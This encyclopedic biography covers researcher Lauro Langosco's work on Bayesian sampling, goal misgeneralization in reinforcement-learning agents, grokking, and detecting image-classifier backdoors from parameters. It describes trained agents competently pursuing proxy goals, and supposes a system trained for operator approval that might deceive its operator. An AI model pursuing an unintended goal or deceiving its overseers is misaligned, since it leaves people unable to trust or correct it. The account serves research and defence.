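# Lauro Langosco: research career from ETH Zurich to AI alignment work at Cambridge

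## ETH Zurich and early work on Bayesian inference

Lauro Langosco di Langosco, who also publishes as Lauro Langosco, is a machine learning researcher best known for work on goal misgeneralization, a failure in which a trained agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. Langosco's documented career begins at ETH Zurich, the Swiss technical university, with research on approximate Bayesian inference. A project at AI Safety Camp, which forms small teams to research AI safety, overlapped with that work and led to the 2022 paper "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning". Langosco then moved to the University of Cambridge as a PhD student of David Krueger, according to a biography from the ARM Fund, a fund for reducing catastrophic risks from AI where Langosco was a program associate. The grant report *April 2023* (Bergal,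 2023) also lists Langosco as a guest manager of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a fund in the effective altruism community that makes grants for work on existential risks, including AI alignment.

Little is on record about Langosco's time at ETH Zurich beyond one piece of research. *Neural Variational Gradient Descent* (Langosco di Langosco, Fortuin and Strathmann, 2021), a preprint from July 2021, lists ETH Zurich as Langosco's affiliation but names no degree or supervisor. A shorter version under the same title, for the Symposium on Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference (Langosco, Fortuin and Strathmann, 2020), lists Cambridge instead, with a note that Langosco did the work at ETH. Its header gives the year as 2020, but the text must be later because its reference list includes preprints from June 2021.

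### Posteriors and samples

The research concerns a problem in Bayesian statistics that is especially severe for neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function built in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called parameters, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. Even a small network has thousands of parameters. Training adjusts them in small steps to reduce the network's errors on example data. The direction of each step comes from a gradient, which is the list of a quantity's slopes with respect to every parameter. The gradient points in the direction in which the quantity rises fastest, so training reduces the error by moving the parameters in the opposite direction.

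Ordinary training ends with a single setting of the parameters, although many other settings may fit the same data about as well and give different answers on new cases. A Bayesian keeps all of them and weighs them by plausibility. Write x for one setting. The prior p(x) is a probability distribution over settings before any data come in, and Bayes' rule turns it into the posterior, the distribution after the data:

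p(x | data) ∝ p(data | x) · p(x)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get probabilities, one must divide the right-hand side by its total over every possible setting, an integral in thousands of dimensions that is usually infeasible to compute. Drawing samples avoids this integral. With a hundred settings sampled from the posterior, one can make a hundred predictions for a new case, average them, and estimate the uncertainty from how much they disagree. A sampler doesn't need the missing constant if it uses only ∇log p(x), the gradient of the log posterior, because the logarithm turns a constant factor into an added constant, whose gradient is zero.

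Classical sampling methods, which take a random walk through the space of parameter settings, work poorly when the dataset is so large that each step can use only a small random batch of it. Variational inference takes less computation. It fits a distribution from a fixed family, such as the Gaussians, but the fit stays wrong if the posterior does not have that shape. Langevin dynamics moves each point a short way along ∇log p and adds random noise, which keeps the points from all collecting at a peak.

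### Stein variational gradient descent and its kernel

Qiang Liu and Dilin Wang proposed another route in 2016. Their Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD) moves a whole set of points, or particles, together, and uses the particles' influence on one another where Langevin dynamics uses noise. In each round, particle xᵢ moves by a small step size ε times

(1/n) Σⱼ [ k(xⱼ, xᵢ) ∇log p(xⱼ) + ∇ₓⱼ k(xⱼ, xᵢ) ]

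Here n is the number of particles and k is the kernel, a function that is typically near 1 for two points close together and near 0 for points far apart. The first term moves a particle along an average of the uphill directions at its neighbours. The second term pushes neighbours apart so they spread over the posterior.

The difficulty is deciding how close particles must be to count as neighbours. The most common kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2h²), has a width h that the user must set. If h is very small, no particle has neighbours and each one climbs to the nearest peak, while if h is very large, the push between particles fades and they move together as a rigid block. Even a sensible h applies to every direction and region, although a posterior can be a hundred times narrower in one direction than in another. The usual rule of thumb sets h² to the median squared distance between particles divided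 by 2 log n, which for 100 particles makes h about a third of the median distance. Langosco di Langosco and colleagues cited earlier findings that SVGD often fails on high-dimensional targets with complex shapes. The attempted remedies they cite all still used a kernel.

### How NVGD works

Neural variational gradient descent (NVGD) is a sampling method in which a neural network learns how to move sample points towards a target distribution. The user does not have to choose a kernel.

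Its starting point is the move one would make with perfect knowledge. Let q be the current distribution of the particles and p the target. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over q of log q(x) − log p(x), measures how far q is from p and is zero only when the two coincide. For a given amount of total movement, the small step that reduces it fastest is

x ← x + ε(∇log p(x) − ∇log q(x))

The first gradient draws particles towards probable regions, and the second drives them away from places where they already crowd.

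In a one-dimensional example, q = N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and p = N(2, 1). Then ∇log p(x) = 2 − x and ∇log q(x) = −x, so the difference is 2 for every x. With ε = 0.1, every point moves right by 0.2, and q becomes N(0.2, 1). The difference is now 1.8, so the next move is 0.18. The gap between the means shrinks by a tenth at each step and falls below 0.2 after 22 steps. Without the ∇log q term, each point would move by 0.1 × (2 − x), and all the points would converge on 2 instead of matching p.

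In that example q keeps a simple formula, but usually the formula is known only at the start, because each move stretches the distribution in some places and squeezes it in others. Tracking q would require computing the determinant of a d × d matrix for every particle, where d is the number of dimensions, and the work for that grows as d³. For a model with 4,594 parameters, the largest tested, d³ is about 97 billion. Langevin dynamics avoids the problem because its noise has the same effect on the distribution as the −∇log q term when the steps are infinitely small. NVGD keeps the noiseless rule and trains a network f, with parameters θ, to approximate the unknown direction.

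How can a network learn a direction that nobody can compute? Langosco di Langosco and colleagues adapted an approach that Will Grathwohl and colleagues had used in 2020 to train a different kind of model. It rests on the Stein discrepancy, which one can write in two ways:

SD(f) = E[ f(x) · (∇log p(x) − ∇log q(x)) ] = E[ f(x) · ∇log p(x) + div f(x) ]

E is the average over q, and div f, the divergence of f, is the sum of the slopes of each component of f along its own coordinate. Integration by parts turns the first form into the second, provided that f times q goes to zero at infinity. The second form does not contain ∇log q, so one can estimate the average from the particles alone.

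Left like this, the quantity would grow without limit as f got larger, so the authors subtracted a penalty on the size of f:

RSD(f) = SD(f) − ½ E‖f(x)‖²

This is the regularized Stein discrepancy. If v = ∇log p − ∇log q is the direction of the ideal update, completing the square gives RSD(f) = ½E‖v‖² − ½E‖f − v‖². Only the last term depends on f, and it is zero when f = v, so the maximizer is v. In the one-dimensional example, a constant f = c has a regularized discrepancy of 2c − c²/2, which is largest at c = 2, the correct value.

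Computing div f exactly takes work that grows as d², so the authors used an estimate due to Michael Hutchinson. They drew a random vector z with independent standard normal entries and computed zᵀ(∇f)z, where ∇f is the matrix of partial derivatives of f. The cross terms average out to zero, so the estimate is right on average, though any single draw is noisy.

The algorithm then alternates between two steps until the particles settle:

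1. Adjust θ by gradient steps that raise the estimated regularized discrepancy on the current particles.
2. Move every particle by ε·f(x).

In the first step, the authors held back some of the particles and stopped training f when its score on them no longer improved. The symposium version mentions a usual maximum of 50 training updates per move. Stopping early matters because a larger divergence at the particles raises the score. With only a finite number of particles, a flexible network could raise its score by being very steep at just those points, while learning nothing about the direction between them.

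On large datasets, the main computation is evaluating ∇log p, which NVGD, SVGD and Langevin dynamics all do once per particle at each step. The paper therefore compared the methods by the number of steps they needed. This is reasonable for large datasets, but it leaves out the time NVGD spends training f.

### What the experiments found

A first test used a 50-dimensional Gaussian with variances from 0.0001 to 1, for which the right direction can be computed. With 1,000 particles drawn from a standard Gaussian, the network came close to the best possible Stein discrepancy within 1,000 training iterations.

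The harder synthetic test was Neal's funnel, a distribution that is very wide at one end and very narrow at the other because the first coordinate sets the spread of all the others exponentially. The authors ran 100 particles in two dimensions and measured the error over ten runs by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of samples. With NVGD's step size, Langevin dynamics converged fast but ended with a larger error because its particles could not get into the narrow end, while a smaller step size made it as accurate as NVGD but took longer. A single Langevin chain of 500,000 steps, sampled every hundredth step, did badly because the remaining points were still correlated.

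This advantage did not carry over to higher dimensions. When Langosco di Langosco and colleagues extended the funnel to as many as 40 dimensions, SVGD got worse, while plain Langevin dynamics did as well as NVGD or better. They offered two likely reasons: they had not enlarged or retuned f as the dimension rose, and MMD gives less and less weight to the one coordinate on which NVGD does better. They also warned that the flat error curves of NVGD and Langevin dynamics were misleading, because the samples from both methods looked worse as the dimension rose, a decline that MMD did not reflect.

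The results for NVGD were even less favourable on real data. The authors fitted a Bayesian logistic regression to Covertype, a dataset of 581,012 observations with 55 features and a yes-or-no label, using 100 particles and batches of 128 observations. All three methods reached about the same test accuracy. The authors then trained a Bayesian neural network with 4,594 parameters on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. NVGD performed poorly in its basic form. With Adam, a common refinement of gradient descent, it reached an accuracy similar to that of SVGD and Langevin dynamics but converged more slowly than both. Accuracy is an indirect test for a sampler, since a set of particles can classify digits well and still misrepresent the posterior.

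The authors attributed the problem to underfitting, meaning that f was too simple to capture the direction it had to learn, and proposed larger or more complex architectures. But the size of f was arguably already part of the problem. The network must output one number for each parameter of the model it samples. For MNIST, they gave it three hidden layers of 256 units, so it had roughly 2.5 million parameters, more than 500 times as many as the digit classifier.

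The two versions of the paper summarize these results differently. In the preprint's conclusion, Langosco and colleagues wrote that NVGD beat its competitors on synthetic benchmarks and "slightly underperforms on Bayesian neural network inference". In the symposium version, they moved the MNIST test to an appendix and concluded that NVGD did at least as well as the other methods, which the appendix does not quite support. In both introductions they also claim that NVGD matches or beats SVGD for a wide range of kernel parameters, but every experiment they describe uses the same standard kernel with the median rule. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a network can learn the ideal direction and that this helps in two dimensions.

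### The co-authors and what followed

Vincent Fortuin was also at ETH. TUM's profile *Dr. Vincent Fortuin* lists doctoral research there on the choice of priors in Bayesian deep learning, then a research fellowship at Cambridge and, from March 2023, a research group at Helmholtz AI in Munich. Fortuin is now also a full professor of probabilistic machine learning, according to UTN's *Prof. Dr. Vincent Fortuin*. Heiko Strathmann worked at DeepMind in London.

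Langosco moved away from Bayesian methods, while Fortuin continued to work on them. The bibliography *Lauro Langosco di Langosco*, which covers 2021 to 2024, lists no follow-up to NVGD using the larger networks that the authors had proposed. The other paper it lists for 2021 is "Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning", and the later titles concern how neural networks generalize and how to make AI systems safe.

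## AI Safety Camp and the paper on goal misgeneralization

Langosco's first documented work on AI safety came out of the 2021 AI Safety Camp, a four-month online programme with six teams. The camp's report, *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp*, lists Jack Koch, James Le and Jacob Pfau as members of one team and Langosco as their external collaborator. Lee Sharkey was on another team, which studied what the neurons of game-playing agents respond to. There is little record of what drew Langosco to the subject.

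The five of them published their results in May as a preprint, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021). They reported cases of goal misgeneralization, which they called by another name at the time. To their knowledge, nobody had demonstrated it in an experiment before.

### Reward, policy and proxy

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its environment, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy, and training adjusts the network's parameters to increase the total reward.

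A trained agent may face conditions that differ from those it saw in training, which researchers call out-of-distribution. Most earlier research on such conditions dealt with capability generalization failures, in which the agent stops acting competently and gets stuck or walks into an obstacle it should have jumped. In goal misgeneralization, the agent still jumps the obstacles but heads for the wrong place.

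The cause of goal misgeneralization is usually a proxy, something that accompanies the intended goal in training but can stop doing so later. If a coin always lies at the right-hand end of a level, running to the end earns the same reward as fetching the coin, so the outcome depends on which policy the network learns more easily. Koch and colleagues expected a network to favour a proxy that is simpler than the true reward, easier to predict, or present at many steps where the reward is rare. They took these factors from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, their main inspiration, and illustrated them with human evolution. Selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people want food, friendship and love, which used to serve that end. A taste for high-calorie food now often leads to obesity.

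A misgeneralizing agent scores poorly on the reward it was trained on, while an agent with a badly chosen reward scores well but produces a result its designer dislikes. Langosco kept to this distinction in a later forum comment about an agent that is rewarded for making people happy and confines them and keeps them on heroin. Langosco wrote that such an agent is doing fine on the training objective, so the fault lies in the specification.

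"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" argues that goal misgeneralization is more dangerous than incompetence, because incompetence leads only to accidents, while a capable agent with the wrong goal can steer towards arbitrarily bad outcomes. This argument concerns future systems. The experiments show that goal misgeneralization occurs, but they involve no harm, so they don't test which failure is more dangerous.

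### The versions and who did what

A workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted the preprint in 2021. The conference website lists it as *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and names only Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey. The full paper followed at ICML 2022 as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The term "objective robustness" came from Hubinger, and "goal misgeneralization" came from Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who had advised the project with Hubinger and also summarized it for the Alignment Newsletter.

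The author list also changed, with Langosco now first, followed by Koch, Sharkey, Pfau and David Krueger, and Le no longer included. According to the contributions statement in the final preprint, Langosco and Koch had independently proposed demonstrating the failure. Sharkey suggested using Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games with automatically generated levels, and came up with the CoinRun test, the paper's best-known example. Sharkey's own camp team was already working with a CoinRun agent, which may explain the choice. Koch, Langosco, Sharkey and Pfau set up and trained the paper's CoinRun agent.

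Langosco and Pfau modified the games, and Langosco ran series of training runs in CoinRun and Maze that varied one setting at a time. Krueger, who became Langosco's PhD supervisor, joined after the first preprint and proposed the formal definition and one further experiment. Krueger, Koch, Langosco and Sharkey did much of the writing. Laurent Orseau, whose earlier work supplied the idea behind the definition, ran an experiment that Langosco and Krueger had specified. Orseau joined after ICML's deadline for adding authors, so is an author of the preprint only.

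### CoinRun

All the agents learned from screen pixels. Unless the paper specifies otherwise, each trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. This variety prevents an agent from memorizing routes, so it has to learn skills that work in levels it has never seen.

In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin at the far right. Langosco and his co-authors trained it on the ordinary game, then tested it in levels with the coin in a random, reachable place. The agent sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but it generally went past it to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before.

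They then trained further agents with the coin placed randomly in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. The more often the coin was moved, the fewer agents ran past it. Adam Shimi, a researcher who commented on the results, observed that 2% was enough to cut this failure to about a third of its former frequency. With 100,000 levels, that is about 2,000 levels in which running right and fetching the coin lead to different places. Shimi also noted that agents died or got stuck more often as the coin moved around more, and suggested that they had learned that running right was not enough but had not become good at anything else.

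### Mazes, keys and chests

The first maze test implemented an idea of Hubinger's. In training, a piece of cheese was always in the upper right corner of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

In both CoinRun and this maze, the agent pursued a position instead of a visible object. The second maze test put the target in a random place, so position was no longer a cue. The agent learned to reach an object of one colour and shape, then had to choose between one that matched its colour and one that matched its shape. It chose the colour match 89% of the time (n = 102). Accounts of the objects differ. In the 2021 preprint, the agent trained with a yellow gem and then chose between a yellow star and a red gem. Later researchers who ran the published code describe training with a yellow line, then a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Whether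 this counts as a failure depends on what the designer wanted, because both choices fit the training reward equally well.

Keys and Chests, which Matthew Barnett had suggested in 2019, tests a goal that is useful only as a means to another. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening one uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, displayed in a corner of the screen. Langosco and his co-authors described its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Shimi proposed "collect all the keys and then open all the chests", which fits much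 of the same behaviour. This case is less clear-cut than CoinRun because the agent still does part of what it should.

### The wall at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the CoinRun agent's goal as "reach the end", but other descriptions are possible. The agent's network has two outputs, an actor that chooses the action and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates help improve the actor during training, but the actor does not use them when choosing an action, so the two outputs can conflict.

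Jacob Hilton and colleagues had earlier found that a CoinRun agent's critic seemed to assign value to the coin. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, their 2021 forum post on the camp project, Koch (username jbkjr) and Langosco put the same published agent into levels with moved coins, and it ran past them too. Using Hilton's tools, they found that the coin generally no longer raised the critic's value estimate. Hilton did not doubt the behaviour, but replied that the agent had been trained on the original CoinRun, while the modified levels came from the slightly different Procgen version, so the test was further from training than Koch and Langosco had realized. They also tracked the critic's estimate through one complete run and found that it rose far more when the end wall came into view than at the coin.

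The 2022 version includes an experiment with a permeable end wall. The agent passed through the wall every time (n = 114), although the critic valued the spot in front of it. The critic had apparently learned to value reaching the wall, while the actor had learned something closer to "keep moving right". Ordinary levels would never reveal that one network contains these two different proxies, because the wall stops the agent at the spot the critic values.

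### Agents and devices

In the 2021 preprint, Koch and colleagues defined a goal informally. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they attributed a goal to a system if doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Taken loosely, this definition could apply to any system, because every policy maximizes some reward, such as one given for doing whatever the policy does. They excluded such rewards but had no formal test.

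The 2022 version has one, based on work by Orseau and colleagues from 2018. It compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of positions and moves that an observer has recorded:

1. An agent has a goal and plans towards it. For each candidate reward R, compute the probability of τ if the system usually takes the best action for R and otherwise moves at random. Average over the candidates, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand. The result is the agent mixture, p_agt(τ).
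2. A device has a fixed table that gives an action for each observation, and no goal. Compute the probability of τ for each possible table, again allowing for random moves, and average in the same way. The result is the device mixture, p_dev(τ).
3. If both explanations were equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent as p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

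If a policy earns little reward in the new environment, the failure is goal misgeneralization when the agent mixture explains the policy's behaviour better than the device mixture, and a capability generalization failure when the device mixture explains it better.

Orseau tried this on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The candidate goals were all the accessible squares, and a device could see only what kind of square lay directly ahead. One possible route goes ten steps right and then ten steps up, with no equally short alternative. An agent heading for the last square would make every move on this route. A device with the rule "if the square ahead is empty, go right" explains the first half, but nearly all the upward steps have to be random slips. Each slip has a probability of at most one in four, so ten of them together have a probability below one in a million. The agent mixture loses much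 less probability, because it only has to divide it among about 400 squares.

One policy in the test took the shortest path to a fixed square even after the true goal had moved, and the calculation gave it a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. An incapable policy, which wandered at random until it reached the one path it had memorized, got 0.0674. The test shows that the definition sorts clear cases correctly, but the authors wrote both policies by hand, the first to imitate the maze agent that ignores the cheese. They did not test the trained networks.

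The scheme would be difficult to extend to systems such as robots and chatbots. "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" says that the mixtures are hard to compute at scale, and someone must also choose the candidate goals in advance. On a grid, one can list every square as a candidate, but no such list exists for them. The paper also notes that a system made up of several agents does not fit the scheme.

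### What counts as an optimizer

The 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues was about mesa-optimization, in which a trained model learns its own search process, directed at its own objective. Langosco and the other authors say that their experiments do not demonstrate this. A policy can misgeneralize without searching. One that simply keeps moving right, for example, needs no plan. The definition depends only on behaviour, so such a policy counts as an agent whenever a goal predicts its moves well enough.

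In a later forum comment, Langosco softened an earlier statement about whether such agents are optimizers, calling the question a matter of definition. Langosco said that one can reasonably regard an agent that reliably solves mazes as an optimizer "even if it does not use explicit search internally". The experiments still leave open what happens inside the network.

Koch and colleagues wrote that the experiments prove that such failures exist, but not that they will occur in problems that matter.

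### Replications and remedies

The choice of colour over shape has received the closest re-examination. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, reproduced the result starting from the original code, but found a flaw in the set-up. The agent sees an image shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, which made the line objects invisible about half the time but the gems only about a fifth of the time. An agent might therefore have gone to the gem because it was the only object in view.

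To rule this out, they built a 5-by-5 maze with redrawn objects that were always visible. Each training run took 40 minutes of processor time instead of the original 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. Most of the first hundred, trained on a yellow line, still strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when the choice was between a yellow gem and a green line, many chose the line and others chose the gem. These agents differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting parameters and the training levels.

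Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced the split to how screens encode colour. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and yellow is red plus green. A network can therefore learn to find a yellow line by its red values or its green ones, and both work in training. An agent that uses the red values has trouble seeing a green line, so it goes to the yellow gem. Agents that use the green values can see both objects and seem to prefer the line. In a further test, an agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line, leaving much of it unexplained. The goal did misgeneralize, as the 2022 paper had reported, but this does not show that agents generally prefer colour to shape.

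"Go to the upper right" is a good summary of the policy of the agent that went to the corner, but the policy responds to several things at once. In a statistical follow-up, Peli looked at decision squares, where the path to the cheese diverges from the path to the corner. Of four suspected influences on the agent's choice there, the data strongly supported two and weakly supported a third, while the fourth was a statistical artifact.

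The result with 2% of moved coins suggested a remedy, which *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) develops mathematically. Suppose the coin is worth 1 point and is out of place in one level in a thousand. An agent that always runs to the end and misses the misplaced coin averages 0.999 points, so training that maximizes the average has almost nothing to gain by correcting it. Regret is the best possible score in a level minus the agent's score. This agent's regret is 0 in ordinary levels and 1, the worst possible value, in the level with the misplaced coin, so minimizing the largest regret requires correcting the agent's behavior there. The paper proves that training that comes close to the best average can still produce goal misgeneralization if the revealing situations are rare enough, and that coming close to the smallest worst-case regret prevents it.

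The guarantee depends on training coming close to that optimum, which practical methods may fail to do, and including at least some revealing situations. Without such situations, the reward fits both goals, which is the problem Koch and colleagues described in 2021. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states this as a lemma. If the training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the different one elsewhere. The paper's definition of goal misgeneralization does not refer to devices and requires only that the agent be robustly capable at the wrong goal.

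Researchers and policy advisers now treat the 2022 paper as a standard reference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, cites both it and the work on minimax regret. It is still hard to predict which goal an agent will learn, a problem the 2022 paper left to future work. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this problem on a much larger scale, with more than 100 training pipelines and more than 250 out-of-distribution environments for each resulting agent. It aims to predict an agent's behaviour in new environments from a description of its training, including training in several successive stages, about which little was known.

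## Doctoral research in David Krueger's group at Cambridge

The group Langosco joined at the University of Cambridge also had a main interest in how networks behave outside their training conditions. David Krueger led it as an assistant professor in the Computational and Biological Learning lab. On the lab's website, Krueger describes work on reward modelling (training a model to predict which outcomes people want), on aligning large general-purpose models, and on how networks learn and generalize. The overall aim is to reduce the risk that out-of-control AI causes human extinction. In the Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger* profile, Krueger asks how to get networks to "generalize in the ways we intend", which is the problem behind goal misgeneralization. Krueger later took a post at the University of Montreal, according to *David Scott Krueger*, a profile from Mila, the AI institute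 there.

The date Langosco began the doctorate is not on public record, but by September 2023 Langosco was helping to supervise a master's thesis at Cambridge. No title or completion date for Langosco's own thesis is on public record either.

### Grokking and double descent

Langosco worked on two exceptions to how researchers traditionally expect overfitting to behave. They expect a network's performance on new examples to level off or get worse once it has fitted its training set too closely. They check this with a test set held back from training, because a network can fit its training examples without learning anything that works on new ones.

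In grokking, a network's test performance stays near chance long after its training performance is almost perfect, and then rises. Alethea Power and colleagues reported it in 2022 in small networks trained on modular arithmetic. Arithmetic modulo 97 works like a clock with 97 hours, numbered 0 to 96. The quotient a/b is the number that gives a when multiplied by b, so 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which is 1 on this clock. The network is trained on part of the table of quotients and tested on the rest. It can reach perfect training accuracy by memorizing the first part, but this doesn't help it fill in the missing entries. In one run on modular addition in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026), training accuracy reached 100% at step 1,000, but test accuracy did not pass 99% until step 33,000.

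In double descent, test error falls, rises and falls again. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described it in 2018 for models of increasing size, where error rises as the models begin to overfit and falls again as they grow further. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues showed that the same curve can appear as a single network trains.

### Patterns learned at different speeds

In *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023) argued that one process produces both grokking and double descent, which Power and colleagues had treated as distinct. Langosco and Xander Davies, then at Harvard University, contributed equally to the paper. Davies and colleagues had presented an earlier version at a NeurIPS workshop in 2022.

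Their idea is that a network uses different mechanisms, or patterns, for different inputs, and learns some patterns faster than others. They distinguish three types:

- A heuristic pattern is fast to learn and generalizes well. In modular division, the rule that 0 divided by anything is 0 is one.
- An overfitting pattern takes a little longer and generalizes poorly. Memorization is the obvious case.
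- A slow-generalizing pattern takes longest and generalizes well. The network's inductive biases, its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others, favour this pattern in the end.

The mathematical model gives each pattern i a probability of classifying a training example correctly at time t:

pᵢ(t) = γᵢ / (1 + exp(−αᵢ(t − bᵢ)))

This is an S-shaped curve that levels off at γᵢ. The number αᵢ sets its steepness, and bᵢ is the time at which it reaches half that level. A training example counts as correct if at least one pattern gets it right, so training accuracy is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃). Each pattern also has a number gᵢ between 0 and 1 that measures how well it generalizes. Test accuracy is calculated by averaging gᵢ over the patterns that succeed on an example, but if the preferred pattern is among them, only its g is used.

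Both curves appear in a simplified case where the heuristic and slow patterns generalize perfectly (g = 1), while the overfitting pattern doesn't generalize at all (g = 0) but eventually fits every training example. For double descent, the heuristic pattern covers 60% of examples and the slow pattern covers 80%. For grokking, the heuristic pattern covers none and the slow pattern covers all of them.

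| After the network learns | Double descent: training | Double descent: test | Grokking: training | Grokking: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the heuristic | 60% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| the overfitting pattern | 100% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| the slow pattern | 100% | 86% | 100% | 100% |

Test accuracy drops to 30% in the double descent case because the overfitting pattern now competes with the heuristic on the examples that the heuristic had handled. Davies and colleagues likewise move between double descent and grokking by changing only γ for the heuristic and slow patterns. However, the grokking result depends on a preference for the slow pattern, which they assume rather than derive from how networks train. Without that preference, test accuracy in the grokking case would stop at 50%, the average of 0 and 1.

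### The experiments

Davies and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on division modulo 97. The standard network had two layers, a width of 128 and a single attention head, the component that combines information from different positions. Training typically ran for 400,000 steps using the AdamW optimizer, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.00001. Weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, which discourages solutions with large parameters.

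Early in training, test accuracy rose briefly above chance and then fell below it. The same small bump appears in the results of Power and colleagues, who had not remarked on it. At the peak the network got 96 test examples right, which matches the heuristic pattern of perfect performance on the cases 0/b and guessing on all the others. The fall below chance probably comes from memorization. For any dividend other than 0, each answer from 1 to 96 occurs exactly once as the divisor varies, so an answer seen with that dividend in training can't be right for a test example with the same dividend. A network that tends to repeat those answers will therefore do worse than one that guesses.

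The authors also claimed that making a network larger has a similar effect to training it for longer. If so, grokking should also appear as network size increases. To test this, they varied the embedding dimension, which is the length of the vector that represents each symbol, and compared networks after the same number of training steps. As the dimension grew, test loss (a measure of error that also takes the network's confidence into account) first fell, then rose sharply around the size at which networks could fit the training set, and eventually fell again. They called this model-wise grokking and claimed to be the first to demonstrate it.

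Davies and colleagues were interested in generalization because of safety. A theory of generalization might predict when a network will acquire a capability, or whether a system trained to win its operator's short-term approval will start to deceive the operator once it is able to. In an appendix, they acknowledged a major drawback, that the same theory could speed up dangerous capabilities. They tentatively argued that people can probably build human-level AI without understanding deep learning much better, but that building it safely probably requires a better theory.

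### Objections and later evidence

A reviewer on an online forum was unconvinced by model-wise grokking. Larger models are known to learn faster and generalize better in the same number of steps, and the reviewer thought this was enough to explain the result. Langosco agreed with the observation and replied that nothing in the paper contradicted it. If larger networks learn faster, moving to a larger one at a fixed step count is like moving further along the training curve, so the rise and fall in test loss should be expected to recur.

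The reviewer also complained that "different speeds" restates the observation, like saying that bricks fall because it is in their nature to fall. It doesn't explain why a network learns some patterns faster. Langosco answered that the paper did not claim to explain everything, and that it was useful because it described two phenomena in the same way, like generalising from bricks and rocks to all objects. This is a fair defence, but it reduces the theory to a classification, whose value depends on whether the two phenomena belong together.

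Evidence from 2026 supports the claim about speeds better than the unification. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) split networks into an encoder, which turns inputs into an internal representation, and a readout, the final layer that turns the representation into an answer. They studied grokking on modular addition, on combining permutations and on a parity problem. In all three, the representation improved gradually, with roughly 5% to 50% of the improvement on test data coming before test accuracy rose sharply. The readout adapted faster and fit the training examples before the representation was good enough to generalize. The two speeds therefore belong to two parts of the network, not to competing patterns. Chou and colleagues do not cite the earlier paper.

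Their double descent example looks different. It appeared only when they deliberately mislabeled some training examples, and it vanished when they removed the wrong labels. During the recovery, the wrong labels increasingly drove the changes to the readout, whereas under Davies and colleagues' account a slow, well-generalizing pattern should take over. The resemblance between the curves is misleading here, though one example can't settle the matter for double descent in general. Chou and colleagues also re-examined a reported case of grokking on handwritten digits and traced it to an unusual training setup, with greatly enlarged starting parameters and only 1,000 of the 60,000 available examples.

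Training settings matter for arithmetic too. Manir and Rupa found that weight decay influenced grokking more than the type of network did, and that too much or too little prevented it. They used a weight decay of 1.0 for their transformers, 100,000 times the value in Davies and colleagues' experiments, so the range that works evidently varies widely between set-ups. A theory of learning speeds would have to predict such effects to be useful for safety, but the 2023 model takes the speeds as given.

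### Detecting backdoors from parameters

Another of Langosco's projects at Cambridge examined trained networks for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted by an attacker. A network with a backdoor works normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a photograph, then produces the output the attacker wants. Ordinary tests are likely to miss the backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger.

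*Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models* (2023), a NeurIPS workshop paper by Langosco, Neel Alex, William Baker, David Quarel, Herbie Bradley and Krueger, proposed looking for backdoors in a network's parameters themselves. A meta-model is a neural network that takes another network's parameters as input and predicts a property of that network, so a whole trained network becomes a single training example. Parameters are awkward inputs because swapping two units in a layer, together with their connections, changes the list of numbers but not the function the network computes.

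Langosco and colleagues trained their meta-model on about 4,000 image classifiers, some clean and some with backdoors. All the classifiers had learned from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. The meta-model detected backdoors with more than 99% accuracy when the triggers came from the same distribution as those in its training data. The researchers report only "some success" on out-of-distribution backdoors, which are the more important test for security because an attacker can invent a new kind of trigger.

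### From verdicts to program code

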